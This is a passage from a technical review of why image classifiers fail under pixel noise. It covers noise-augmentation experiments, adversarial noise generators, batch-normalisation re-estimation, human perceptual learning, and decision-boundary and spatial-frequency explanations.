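the average of −log q(y | clip(x + δ)) over training images and random noise,

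where x is the image, y its correct label, δ Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and q the probability the network gives to y. The quantity −log q is 0 if the network is certain of the right label, 0.69 if it gives the label a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01.

The network processed images in batches of 70 and adjusted its weights after each batch. Only half of the images in each batch received noise. The other half stayed clean to protect the network's accuracy on images without noise.

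The choice of σ mattered greatly, and the best single value was about 0.5, stronger than the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues also trained a version on speckle noise, which is not one of the benchmark's 15 test corruptions. The table gives top-1 accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | The 12 other corruptions |
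|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 29 | 27 | 24 | 42.3 |
| Speckle noise | – | 55 | 58 | 49 | about 45 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 58 | 59 | 57 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise, five values of σ | 76.1 | 67 | 65 | 64 | 45.2 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 41 | 41 | 38 | 50.4 |

Training on speckle raised the network's accuracy by between 25 and 31 points on the three noise types in the test, none of which were in its training data. Training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on impulse noise by 33 points. Both results are the kind of transfer that Geirhos and colleagues had failed to find.

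Training on noise helped less, and less consistently, on corruptions other than noise. With σ = 0.5, accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on blur that imitates frosted glass and from 45% to 55% on pixelated images, but it did not change on low-contrast images and fell from 46% to 44% on fog. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, did better than noise training on the 12 non-noise corruptions but much worse on noise.

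Rusak and colleagues also measured the length a random change had to reach before the network mislabeled the image. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the median was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. After training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, the medians rose to 74.8 and 74.9. The training helped as much with uniform noise as with Gaussian noise, and the two were equally hard for this network at equal strength.

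### Noise from a second network

Rusak and colleagues next replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a small second network, the generator, which learns what confuses the classifier most. If θ stands for the classifier's weights and φ for the generator's, the training seeks

the minimum over θ of the maximum over φ of the average of −log q(y | clip(x + δ)),

where δ now comes from the generator. The procedure works as follows.

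1. The generator receives random values from a bell curve and passes them through four layers of 1-by-1 filters. These filters handle every pixel by itself, so the noise at one pixel stays independent of the noise at its neighbours.
2. A scaling step gives the noise a fixed length of 135, counted after clipping. This is the average length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping (without clipping it would be about 194).
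3. The classifier labels the noisy images, and the generator's weights shift in the direction that increases the classifier's errors.
4. The classifier's weights then shift in the direction that reduces its errors. Half of its images are clean, 30% carry noise from the current generator and 20% carry noise from earlier versions, which keeps the classifier from forgetting patterns it had already mastered.
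5. Three times in every pass through the training set, a new generator starts from scratch and replaces the old one, which may have settled on a pattern that is no longer the most harmful.

After 80 passes, the classifier's accuracy was 76.0% on clean images, 65% on Gaussian noise, 66% on shot noise and 64% on impulse noise. On the 12 other corruptions it reached 47.7%, only 0.6 points above plain Gaussian training with σ = 0.5. Most of the improvement on the benchmark therefore came from plain Gaussian training.

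The generator is more informative about which noise is hardest. Its noise fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 at a median length of about 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. Both types are independent from pixel to pixel and their lengths are measured the same way, so the distribution of the random values alone can make one noise far more harmful than another. Training against the generator raised the median for its noise to 95, compared with only 32 after plain Gaussian training.

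A variant used 3-by-3 filters in one layer, so neighbouring pixels could share a pattern. This raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, probably because snowflakes also cover several pixels. Average accuracy over the non-noise corruptions fell slightly, to 47.0%.

### Noise on every training image

A year earlier, Ford and colleagues had trained Inception v3 from scratch with Gaussian noise added to every image, drawing σ uniformly between 0 and 0.4. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% on Gaussian noise and from 38.0% to 66.4% on impulse noise, but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on low-contrast images. Fog and low contrast shrink the brightness differences that mark an object, and a network trained on strong noise may have learned to ignore small differences.

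The gain on noise was fragile. The public ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail. Ford and colleagues tested their network on these files and on uncompressed images with noise added in memory. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, accuracy was 57% without compression and 10% with it, although people can hardly see the difference. In one example, the network labelled the uncompressed picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed one "submarine".

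Rusak and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own recipe, using an Inception v3 already trained on clean images, and tested the network on the compressed files.

| Inception v3 | Clean | Gaussian noise, uncompressed | Gaussian noise, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, ordinary | 75.9% | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Ford and colleagues, σ up to 0.4 | 74.2% | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ordinary | 77.2% | – | 42.0% |
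| Rusak and colleagues, σ = 0.4 | 78.1% | – | 60.8% |

Compression removed nearly all of the benefit for Ford and colleagues' network, which had apparently adapted to the exact statistics of uncompressed Gaussian noise. The network fine-tuned with half the images clean still had a gain of 19 points after compression, though the comparison does not separate the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the clean images.

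*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) adds Gaussian noise only inside a square patch at a random position, leaving the rest of the image clean. On ImageNet, patches of varying size up to 250 pixels wide worked best, with σ up to 1.0. The next table compares this with noise over the whole image. The errors are relative to an ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 1.00, and come from 12 of the ImageNet-C corruptions without JPEG compression.

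| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error | Corruption error without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, whole image | 75.6% | 0.898 | 0.991 |
| ResNet-50, patch | 76.0% | 0.872 | 0.969 |
| ResNet-200, ordinary | 78.6% | 0.881 | 0.883 |
| ResNet-200, whole image | 78.7% | 0.795 | 0.881 |
| ResNet-200, patch | 78.7% | 0.736 | 0.818 |

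Training ResNet-50 with noise over the whole image lowered its error by about 10% overall but by less than 1% on corruptions other than noise. Training with patches of noise lowered both errors more, with a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images. In ResNet-200, which is four times as deep, patches also lowered the error on non-noise corruptions by about 7%.

The whole-image noise that Lopes and colleagues used may have been too weak to show the method's full effect. They chose its strength partly to preserve accuracy on clean images, and for ResNet-200 they describe even σ up to 0.2 as a higher setting. Rusak and colleagues got their best results at σ = 0.5.

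### The cost in clean accuracy

Ford and colleagues measured how the loss of accuracy grows with the noise. Each column in the table describes a separate Inception v3 network, and the last row gives its accuracy on test images with the same noise setting it was trained on.

| σ in training | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.9% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 74.2% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
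| Accuracy with noise | – | 73.9% | 70.9% | 65.2% | 59.7% | 54.0% |

Even at σ = 0.8, the network lost only 3.5 points on clean images. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 0.2 points at σ = 0.5, and their Inception v3 gained 0.9 at σ = 0.4. But their ordinary networks did not receive the extra rounds of training, so longer training may partly explain these results.

Networks trained on noisy images still misclassify some noisy images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but 77.5% on new ones, because it had partly memorised the training images.

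Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) report in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* that networks can be trained on noise without reducing their accuracy on clean images. Their method alternates between clean and noisy periods. In the standard schedule, five passes through clean images precede one pass in which every image is noisy. Weight changes in the noisy pass are 40% as large as those in the last clean pass, because sudden noise can otherwise destabilize training.

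The CIFAR-100 experiments used WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, trained from scratch on small photographs in 100 classes. The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both fine-tuned. All figures are percentage error rates averaged over five runs.

| Network | Noise in training | Clean error | Mean corruption error | Same, without noise types |
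|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | None | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| WideResNet | Gaussian | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| WideResNet | Impulse | 24.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 25.8 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian | 25.5 | 88.2 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Impulse | 25.1 | 87.3 | 86.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 20.1 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Gaussian | 19.5 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Impulse | 20.0 | 67.7 | 65.7 |

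Clean error fell in every case, but by less than one point, and some of these gains are within the margin of error. The gain in robustness for ResNet-50 is also small, 1.8 points at best, whereas Rusak and colleagues lowered the mean corruption error of the same design from 77 to 64. The starting value of 89.1 is strangely high compared with their 77, which suggests different scoring or a weaker starting network. Only the changes can therefore be compared, and only loosely.

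Wiemann and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks benefit more from training on impulse noise and transformers from training on Gaussian noise. Their ImageNet results fit this, but on CIFAR-100 the convolutional WideResNet became more robust with Gaussian noise than with impulse noise.

Clean accuracy falls again when the noise has more influence on training. In a WideResNet trained with Gaussian noise, increasing the weight changes in noisy passes from 40% to 200% of the size of those in clean passes lowered the corruption error from 47.5 to 43.5 but raised the clean error from 24.9 to 26.9. An engineer can therefore adjust this percentage to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

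A small share of noisy training images may be enough to make a network robust if the type of noise it will face is known in advance. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the share of noisy training images from 0% to 100% and repeating the training ten times for each share. When trained only on clean images, the network scored about 25% on images with salt-and-pepper noise (p = 0.2). When 10% to 20% of its training images had this noise, it scored about 91%. Its accuracy on clean images was about 91% after training with this noise and about 92% after training with lighter noise (p = 0.05).

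Of the three distortions that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested at full strength, trained networks coped best with salt-and-pepper noise (p = 0.2), ahead of blur and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. At p = 0.2, four pixels in five keep their exact values, so a network that learns to ignore black and white dots still has most of the picture. The noise strengths were poorly matched, since the salt-and-pepper noise changes a mid-grey pixel by a root-mean-square average of 57 grey levels and the Gaussian noise by 128 before clipping. But the rise from 25% to 91% shows that most of the difficulty of salt-and-pepper noise came from unfamiliarity. Each network was tested only on the noise it was trained on, so the results don't show whether the training helps with other kinds of noise.

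### Why the transfer results differ

| Experiment | Starting point | Images without noise | Noise in training | Effect on other noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Random weights | About one in eight | Salt-and-pepper, p up to 0.95 | Near chance on uniform |
| Ford and colleagues | Random weights | Almost none, but many with light noise | Gaussian, σ from 0 to 0.4 | Impulse: 38% to 66% |
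| Rusak and colleagues | Trained network | Half | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Impulse: 24% to 57% |
| Rusak and colleagues | Trained network | Half | Speckle | Gaussian: 29% to 55% |

Fine-tuning helps, but transfer to other types of noise does not depend on it. Rusak and colleagues report that training from scratch gave worse results, but they give no figures. Ford and colleagues started from random weights, and their network still improved greatly on impulse noise.

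Rusak and colleagues suggest that noise strength explains Geirhos's result. Half of the salt-and-pepper levels in the 2018 training replaced at least 50% of the pixels, and a network trained mostly on such images may learn features that work only on them. Ford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 partly support this explanation. Average accuracy over all corruptions was 76.3% for the ordinary network, 81.2% after training with σ up to 0.1, and 74.7% after training with σ up to 0.4. However, the stronger noise did not prevent transfer between noise types. Accuracy on speckle noise rose from 62.8% for the ordinary network to 91.1% after the weaker training and 84.6% after the stronger. Accuracy fell on some other corruptions, such as low contrast, where it dropped from 92.2% to 58.9% after the weaker training and 41.5% after the stronger.

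Mixing clean images into training seems to make strong noise less harmful. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, Wiemann and colleagues alternated ten passes over clean images with five over images corrupted by impulse noise at p = 0.65, well within the heavier half of Geirhos's range. The network was more accurate on clean images than one trained only on clean images, and more accurate on noisy images than one trained only on noisy images.

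The particular pair of noise types may also matter. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise can succeed by ignoring black and white pixels and relying on the rest, but uniform noise leaves hardly any pixels untouched. Training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 exposes a network to both kinds of damage, because clipping turns about 32% of mid-grey values pure black or white and the noise alters the others. This explanation is incomplete, because the widest uniform noise in Geirhos's training also clipped some pixels, and that network still failed on salt-and-pepper noise. And when Wiemann and colleagues added interleaved impulse noise to AugMix training, ResNet-50 improved slightly on every corruption in ImageNet-C, including Gaussian noise.

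Heavy noise with few clean images is therefore the most likely reason for the failures of 2018, but none of these researchers varied one factor at a time. A direct test would be to train networks from scratch on salt-and-pepper noise with p up to 0.3, once with half the images clean and once with none, and test both on uniform noise at several strengths. Until someone does this, the 2018 result is evidence that transfer between noise types can fail completely, but not that it usually does.

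### Whether experience explains human robustness

If networks can learn to withstand noise, people may have learned it too. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, tested whether adults still improve with practice. They mixed each greyscale photograph S with Gaussian noise N:

T = w·S + (1 − w)·N,

where N has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/6. A w of 1 gives the clean photograph, and a w of 0 gives only noise. Because a low w also weakens the photograph, the noise relative to the picture has a standard deviation of (1 − w)/(6w). This is 0.11 at w = 0.6 and 0.67 at w = 0.2.

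In the first experiment, 20 people practised on 800 photographs in four sessions of about an hour. The noise over each photograph gradually faded until the participant stopped it and chose one of 16 categories, eight of animals and eight of objects. The participant then painted over the parts that had helped them recognise the picture. Before and after the training, Jang and Tong showed new photographs for 200 milliseconds and found the w at which each person was right 57% of the time. After practice, people needed a lower w, so they could recognise unfamiliar pictures in heavier noise.

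A second experiment, with 32 other people, examined what people learn from practice. Half practised only on animals and half only on objects, with 400 photographs each. Both groups improved on the categories they had practised and showed no significant improvement on the others. The evidence is clearer for the animal group, in which all 16 people improved. In the object group, 13 of 16 improved, and the difference between practised and unpractised categories was only marginally significant. People had apparently learned how particular kinds of things look in noise, rather than how to filter out noise in general.

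Jang and Tong gave the same pictures to six convolutional networks that had been trained on clean images. The networks performed much worse than people at first, but after training they matched people on the trained categories. Unlike people, they also improved on untrained categories, though less. Jang and Tong then tried training the networks on moderate noise first, with w between 0.6 and 1, until they matched untrained people. After this, training on heavy noise helped mainly with the trained categories, as it had with people.

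VGG-19 improved on all categories when Jang and Tong let only its first four layers change during training, but almost only on the categories it had practised when they let only layers 13 to 19 change. They infer that adults' early visual processing is already well adapted to noise, and that new practice changes later stages.

The experiment supports the idea that general resistance to noise comes first, but it does not show where people get that resistance. A network acquired it by training on moderate noise. People could acquire it from seeing rain, snow and dim light, or they could be born with much of it. In either case, they would begin Jang and Tong's experiment in the same state.

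In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, Tong and Jang (2026) propose that people become robust by often encountering difficult viewing conditions, and that networks trained under similar conditions should become more robust and more like people. They emphasize blur, which is common in everyday vision and may teach the viewer to rely on overall shape instead of local texture.

People rarely see pixel noise outside a screen, so practice can explain resistance to it only if practice with one kind of difficulty helps with another. Jang and Tong cite their earlier work, in which networks trained on a mixture of clear and blurred images improved on 14 of 19 corruptions, including noise. In the 2025 experiment, training on Gaussian noise helped the networks with impulse, shot and speckle noise but only slightly with blur.

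*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) is a stronger demonstration that the training does not need to include noise. A newborn sees blurred, pale and low-contrast images, and vision sharpens over years. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and altered a network's training images to match. In their main version, each pass through the training set represents two months of life.

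The alteration has three parts. A blur imitates weak eyesight, and mixing each picture with its greyscale copy imitates weak colour vision. To imitate poor sensitivity to contrast, the program splits the image into its spatial frequencies and deletes every component whose power is below

P · β · (1 − C),

where P is the power of the strongest component, C is the contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how strict the rule is. (At later ages, the program also divides this threshold by a number that grows with age.) With β = 0.0001 and C near 0, the image keeps only components with at least a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. Large, high-contrast structures survive, and faint texture disappears.

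Although the training images contained no added noise, the resulting ResNet-50 was about twice as accurate as a conventionally trained one at high severities of Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise. When Lu and colleagues trained networks with each of the three alterations alone, contrast sensitivity contributed most to robustness, while blur and faded colour helped little against noise. This fits poorly with the special role that Tong and Jang give to blur.

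Accuracy on clean images depended on the version. After training on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, the ordinary network scored 63.0% on clean images, and the main version scored 4.3 points lower. A version trained with the simulated childhood sped up twofold scored 65.0% and also became more robust.

Lu and colleagues also shuffled the stages to see whether their order matters. The network trained in the natural order relied more on shape than the one trained on the same alterations in random order. This result is about shape and doesn't show whether the order matters for noise.

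In Huber and colleagues' experiment, 4- to 6-year-olds kept 82% of their accuracy on clean images when salt-and-pepper noise replaced a fifth of the pixels. This rules out any explanation that requires decades of practice, but experience could still explain the result. A few hundred noisy pictures were enough to change adults' thresholds, and a four-year-old has already passed through the years when vision is most blurred and least sensitive to contrast. If children learn to rely on large, high-contrast structures during those years, we would expect them to resist noise early, even if they had never seen salt-and-pepper noise.

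Children would also resist noise early if the ability were inborn. Lu and colleagues compared their networks with children only on the use of shape, so a useful next step would be to stop training at simulated ages of 4, 8 and 12 and test the networks on Huber's noisy pictures. If early poor vision is responsible, the networks should already resist moderate noise at a simulated age of 4 and improve mainly on heavy noise after that.

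Children born with cataracts, a clouding of the eye's lens, could help show whether people's ability to recognise objects in noise comes from experience or is inborn. Lu and colleagues note that some of these children have lasting difficulty recognising configurations after surgeons remove the cataracts, probably because they missed part of normal development. If the same children also recognised objects in noise less well than others their age, despite good eyesight when tested, that would favour experience.

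## Mathematical explanations of noise sensitivity

Training on noise can remove much of a network's sensitivity to it, but the reason networks trained on clean photographs fail still needs explaining. Researchers have tried to explain this failure by tracking noise through the network's layers, measuring how close images lie to the boundary between classes, and comparing the spatial frequencies of photographs and noise. The calculations below omit clipping unless otherwise noted.

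### Noise in a single filter

If every pixel beneath a filter with weights w₁ to wₖ carries independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the filter's output changes by w₁n₁ + … + wₖnₖ, where n₁ to nₖ are the noise values. The variances of independent values add up, so this change has

standard deviation = σ · √(w₁² + … + wₖ²) = σ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the filter. A 3-by-3 averaging filter has nine weights of 1/9 and a length of 1/3, so it cuts the noise to a third. The filter that subtracts a pixel from its right-hand neighbour has weights −1 and 1 and a length of √2, so it makes the noise 1.41 times as large.

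Doubling all the weights would double the noise and the response to the picture alike, so the ratio between the two matters more than the noise itself. With σ = 0.1:

| Filter | Picture | Clean response | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 3 by 3 pixels | Grey patch of brightness 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.033 | 15 |
| Difference between two neighbouring pixels | Edge with a brightness step of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.141 | 1.4 |
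| Difference between two blocks of 10 by 10 pixels | The same edge | 0.20 | 0.014 | 14 |

The last two filters detect the same edge, but the larger one averages 100 pixels on each side and is ten times as reliable. Edge detection therefore works quite well under noise if the edge is long and the filter is large.

Any filter whose weights have norm 1 outputs noise with the same standard deviation σ as the pixel noise, whether its pattern is smooth or fine. Filters that detect fine detail are more affected by noise because their signal is weak. A hair or a thread covers few pixels and often differs only slightly in brightness from its surroundings.

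In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) scored the first-stage channels of a ResNet-18 by how much their outputs changed relative to the change in the image. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was smaller when they kept only the more stable half of the channels than when they kept only the less stable half.

For speckle, the output noise is σ · √(w₁²x₁² + … + wₖ²xₖ²), where x₁ to xₖ are the original pixel values. With σ = 0.5, the two-pixel edge filter has output noise of 0.07 where the brightness is 0.10 and 0.57 where it is 0.80. Salt-and-pepper noise also weakens the signal. The average value of a pixel becomes (1 − p)x + p/2, so at p = 0.2 a brightness step of 0.20 shrinks to 0.16 on average.

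### Rectification and pooling

If a network only multiplied and added, noise with mean 0 would leave its average output unchanged. Rectification breaks this balance. On a plain wall, an edge filter should return 0 everywhere. Noise with standard deviation s makes its output positive half the time and negative half the time, and rectification removes only the negative half. The average becomes

s / √(2π) ≈ 0.40s,

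with a standard deviation of 0.58s.

Where the filter already responds to a real edge with strength m, the average after rectification is

m · Φ(m/s) + s · φ(m/s).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and φ(t) is the height of that curve at t. For m = 2s the result is 2.01s, so noise barely changes the response at a strong edge. Because noise raises the output where there is nothing to detect, the difference between edge and wall shrinks from 2s to about 1.6s.

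Max pooling adds to the shift. The largest of four independent Gaussian values averages 1.03s, or 1.05s if rectification comes first. (Neighbouring filter outputs share pixels and are not fully independent, so the exact figure in a network differs.)

Later layers average out the random part of the noise much better than the shift. A 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels adds up 576 values. If all its weights are 1 and its inputs are independent, the shifts add up to 576 × 0.40s = 230s, while the random parts largely cancel and leave a standard deviation of √576 × 0.58s = 14s. A trained filter has positive and negative weights, so some of the shift cancels too. The remaining shift is nearly the same for every picture, which may be one reason networks give the same answer for almost all very noisy images.

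### Mismatched batch-normalisation statistics

Suppose a batch-normalisation layer has stored a mean μ = 0.10 and a standard deviation τ = 0.20 for one channel, and noise raises the channel's actual mean to 0.30 and its standard deviation to 0.25. The normalised values then have mean 1 and standard deviation 1.25 instead of 0 and 1, so later layers receive inputs in a range they were not trained on.

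Researchers can test how much this matters by replacing the stored statistics with new ones from noisy images, leaving all the weights as they are. This needs no labels. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, combined old and new statistics:

mean used = (N · μ_old + n · μ_new) / (N + n),

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of corrupted images available and N sets how much weight the old statistics keep.

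For ResNet-50, the mean corruption error over all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions fell from 76.7 to 62.2 with all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity. It fell to 65.0 with eight images and to 71.4 with just one. All 25 networks in a standard software library improved, typically by about 10 points. These are the error rates of ResNet-50 on noise, averaged over the severities:

| Noise | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics |
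|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot and impulse, average | 73.3% | 58.4% |
| Speckle | 64.5% | 51.2% |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that shifts in mean and variance explain most of the loss on corrupted images, but their figures support a smaller share for noise. The network's error on clean images was 23.9%, so the first three noise types added about 49 percentage points. Correcting each channel's mean and variance removed 15 of those points, or 30%. For speckle noise, it removed 33% of the added error.

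The reverse experiment shows that wrong statistics can cause failure by themselves. The network classified clean photographs with its weights unchanged, but used statistics from corrupted images. Its error averaged 93.6% with statistics from images with Gaussian, shot or impulse noise. It was 81.1% with statistics from speckled images and 44% with those from the weather corruptions.

The different noise types shift the statistics in similar ways. Schneider and colleagues measured the shift in a channel as

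squared distance = [(μ_new − μ_old)² + (τ_new − τ_old)²] / τ_old²,

and averaged the distance over the network. A straight line fitted to the five severities of speckle predicted an average error of 69.7% for the other three noise types, close to the true 73.3%. They suggest that this similarity may explain why training on Gaussian noise helps with other noise.

Batch normalisation does not cause the shift, which also occurs in networks without it. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that batch normalisation made VGG-19 more accurate under noise. Two versions of ResNet-50 without batch normalisation had mean corruption errors of 72.4 and 72.0, slightly better than the ordinary version but about 10 points worse than the version with new statistics. Networks without these layers have no stored statistics to correct.

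The method no longer helped when Schneider and colleagues mixed all corruptions and severities in one set, because a single mean cannot fit them all. It also barely changed the mean corruption error of a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, which went from 51.7 to 51.6. Very large training sets may already remove much of this shift.

In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the same idea on each noise type separately. They used a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 images corrupted at severity 3 and computed new batch normalization statistics from 32 images. For comparison, they trained networks on each noise type.

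| Noise | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics | Trained on this noise | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 53% |
| Shot | 46.3% | 63.7% | 88.4% | 41% |
| Impulse | 59.2% | 66.4% | 91.5% | 22% |

New statistics helped least with impulse noise. This is plausible because most pixel values under impulse noise are still correct, so subtracting a new mean shifts the undamaged outputs without removing the few extreme ones. Statistics from only 32 images also do some harm, lowering accuracy on brightened images, which the network already handled well, from 90.4% to 82.6%. This harm may hide part of the benefit for impulse noise, where the network had less to gain.

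The early layers matter most. A VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 72.9% across all corruptions with stored statistics. Replacing the statistics in only the first third of the network raised this to 82.4%, while replacing them in only the last third left it at 72.8%. These results fit a shift that starts in the first filters and spreads to later layers.

### Distance to a flat boundary

A different explanation treats the whole network as one function. Every image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and the network divides this space into regions, one for each class. Suppose the boundary nearest to an image is flat and lies at distance d. Noise moves the image across this boundary only if it shifts the image by more than d in the direction straight toward the boundary.

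The movement in that direction is the output of a linear filter of length 1. Under Gaussian noise it therefore has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The probability of an error is

μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ and μ now stands for the error rate. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 and the boundary lies 0.23 away. The noise itself is far longer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8, about 167 times the distance to the boundary.

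Ford and colleagues use this formula to connect random noise with adversarial perturbations. If the boundary is flat, a network that misclassifies even 1% of the noisy versions of a picture must also misclassify some version that looks identical to the original.

The formula also gives a steep accuracy curve. For a boundary at distance 0.233:

| σ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | about 1 in 600,000 | 1% | 12% | 28% |

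Doubling σ from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the error rate from negligible to measurable. A network can therefore seem immune to light noise and still have a decision boundary very close to the image.

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy versions of each test image, then searched for the nearest adversarial error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noise. Most images lay close to the predicted line. The search may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter than the measured ones.

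They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If 1% of the noisy versions of an image at σ = 0.1 are errors, then at least half of the noisy versions lie within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the theorem allows. The networks they tested were already close to this limit, so errors could be much further from noisy images only if the networks made fewer errors in noise. However, the theorem does not limit how far the clean image is from an error.

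### Where the boundary is not flat

Ford and colleagues' panda example shows one problem. From the image's rate of "miniature poodle" errors at σ = 0.08, the formula predicts such an error at distance 0.246, fairly close to the 0.189 they found. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the classifier would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Either the boundary curves away, or noise produces the "indri" error far more often than the "miniature poodle" error.

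Adversarial training can also change the relation between a network's error rate in noise and the distance to its nearest errors. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's nearest errors were further away than expected from its error rate in noise. A similar network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one, but did no better in noise.

On larger images the link between the two kinds of robustness is disputed. Rusak and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ImageNet network did worse than an ordinary one on several corruptions. Benz and colleagues found that two adversarially trained ResNet-50s averaged 31.1% and 23.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C, against 39.2% for an ordinary one. New normalisation statistics raised these averages to 46.9%, 38.1% and 48.7%, so most of the first network's deficit came from mismatched statistics. The averages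 include blur, fog and other corruptions that the formula does not cover.

The flat-boundary formula is most useful for light noise. One flat boundary cannot produce an error rate above 50%, however large σ is, because half of all random movements lead away from it, but AlexNet's average error on Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C was 88.6%. This is partly because a network with 1,000 classes has many boundaries, and noise can cross any of them. Another likely cause is the shift from rectification and pooling, which moves noisy images in a common direction. The flat-boundary model leaves this shift out because it assumes that class scores change in proportion to the noise, which makes their average change zero.

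### Spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of waves, each with its own spatial frequency, direction and strength. The strength of one wave is again the output of a linear filter of length 1, so independent pixel noise adds the same amount, σ, to every wave. But photographs have most of their energy (squared strength) at low frequencies. In many photographs, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. A wave with ten times the frequency then has about a tenth of the strength against the same noise, so noise hides fine detail first.

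This harms a network only if it relies on fine detail. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that networks can rely on it. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs with only the high frequencies left. These pictures were almost invisible to people, but the networks classified more than half of them correctly. With only the lowest frequencies left, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy still exceeded 30%.

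They then measured a network's sensitivity to each frequency by adding a wave of that frequency, at a fixed strength, to every test image and recording the error rate. Networks with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise made them much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. Yin and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added random noise restricted to a band of frequencies to CIFAR-10 images. In the narrowest low-frequency band, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the one trained on noise, but it did far worse with high-frequency noise.

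If high-frequency noise were the whole problem, removing high frequencies should solve it. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a low-pass filter in front, which removes all frequencies above a chosen cutoff, and compared it with noise training. The accuracies below are for ImageNet-C noise without JPEG compression.

| ResNet-50 | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 44.9% | 42.9% | 42.1% |
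| Low-pass filter in front | 70.8% | 49.0% | 48.9% | 47.4% |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 69.6% | 68.2% | 67.9% |

The filter keeps a 45 by 45 square of the 224 by 224 frequencies, so it removes 96% of the noise energy and cuts the noise in each pixel to about a fifth. Yet accuracy on Gaussian noise rose by only 4 points, compared with 25 for noise training, which left all the noise in the image. The network with the filter probably still relies on the finest detail that remains, where the noise is as strong as before. The ordinary network's sensitivity to nearly all frequencies is consistent with this explanation.

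Frequency also does not predict some effects of training. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. Training on this noise lowered accuracy on the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, although it should have helped if matching the frequencies were enough. They suspect that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs hold much of their information at low frequencies.

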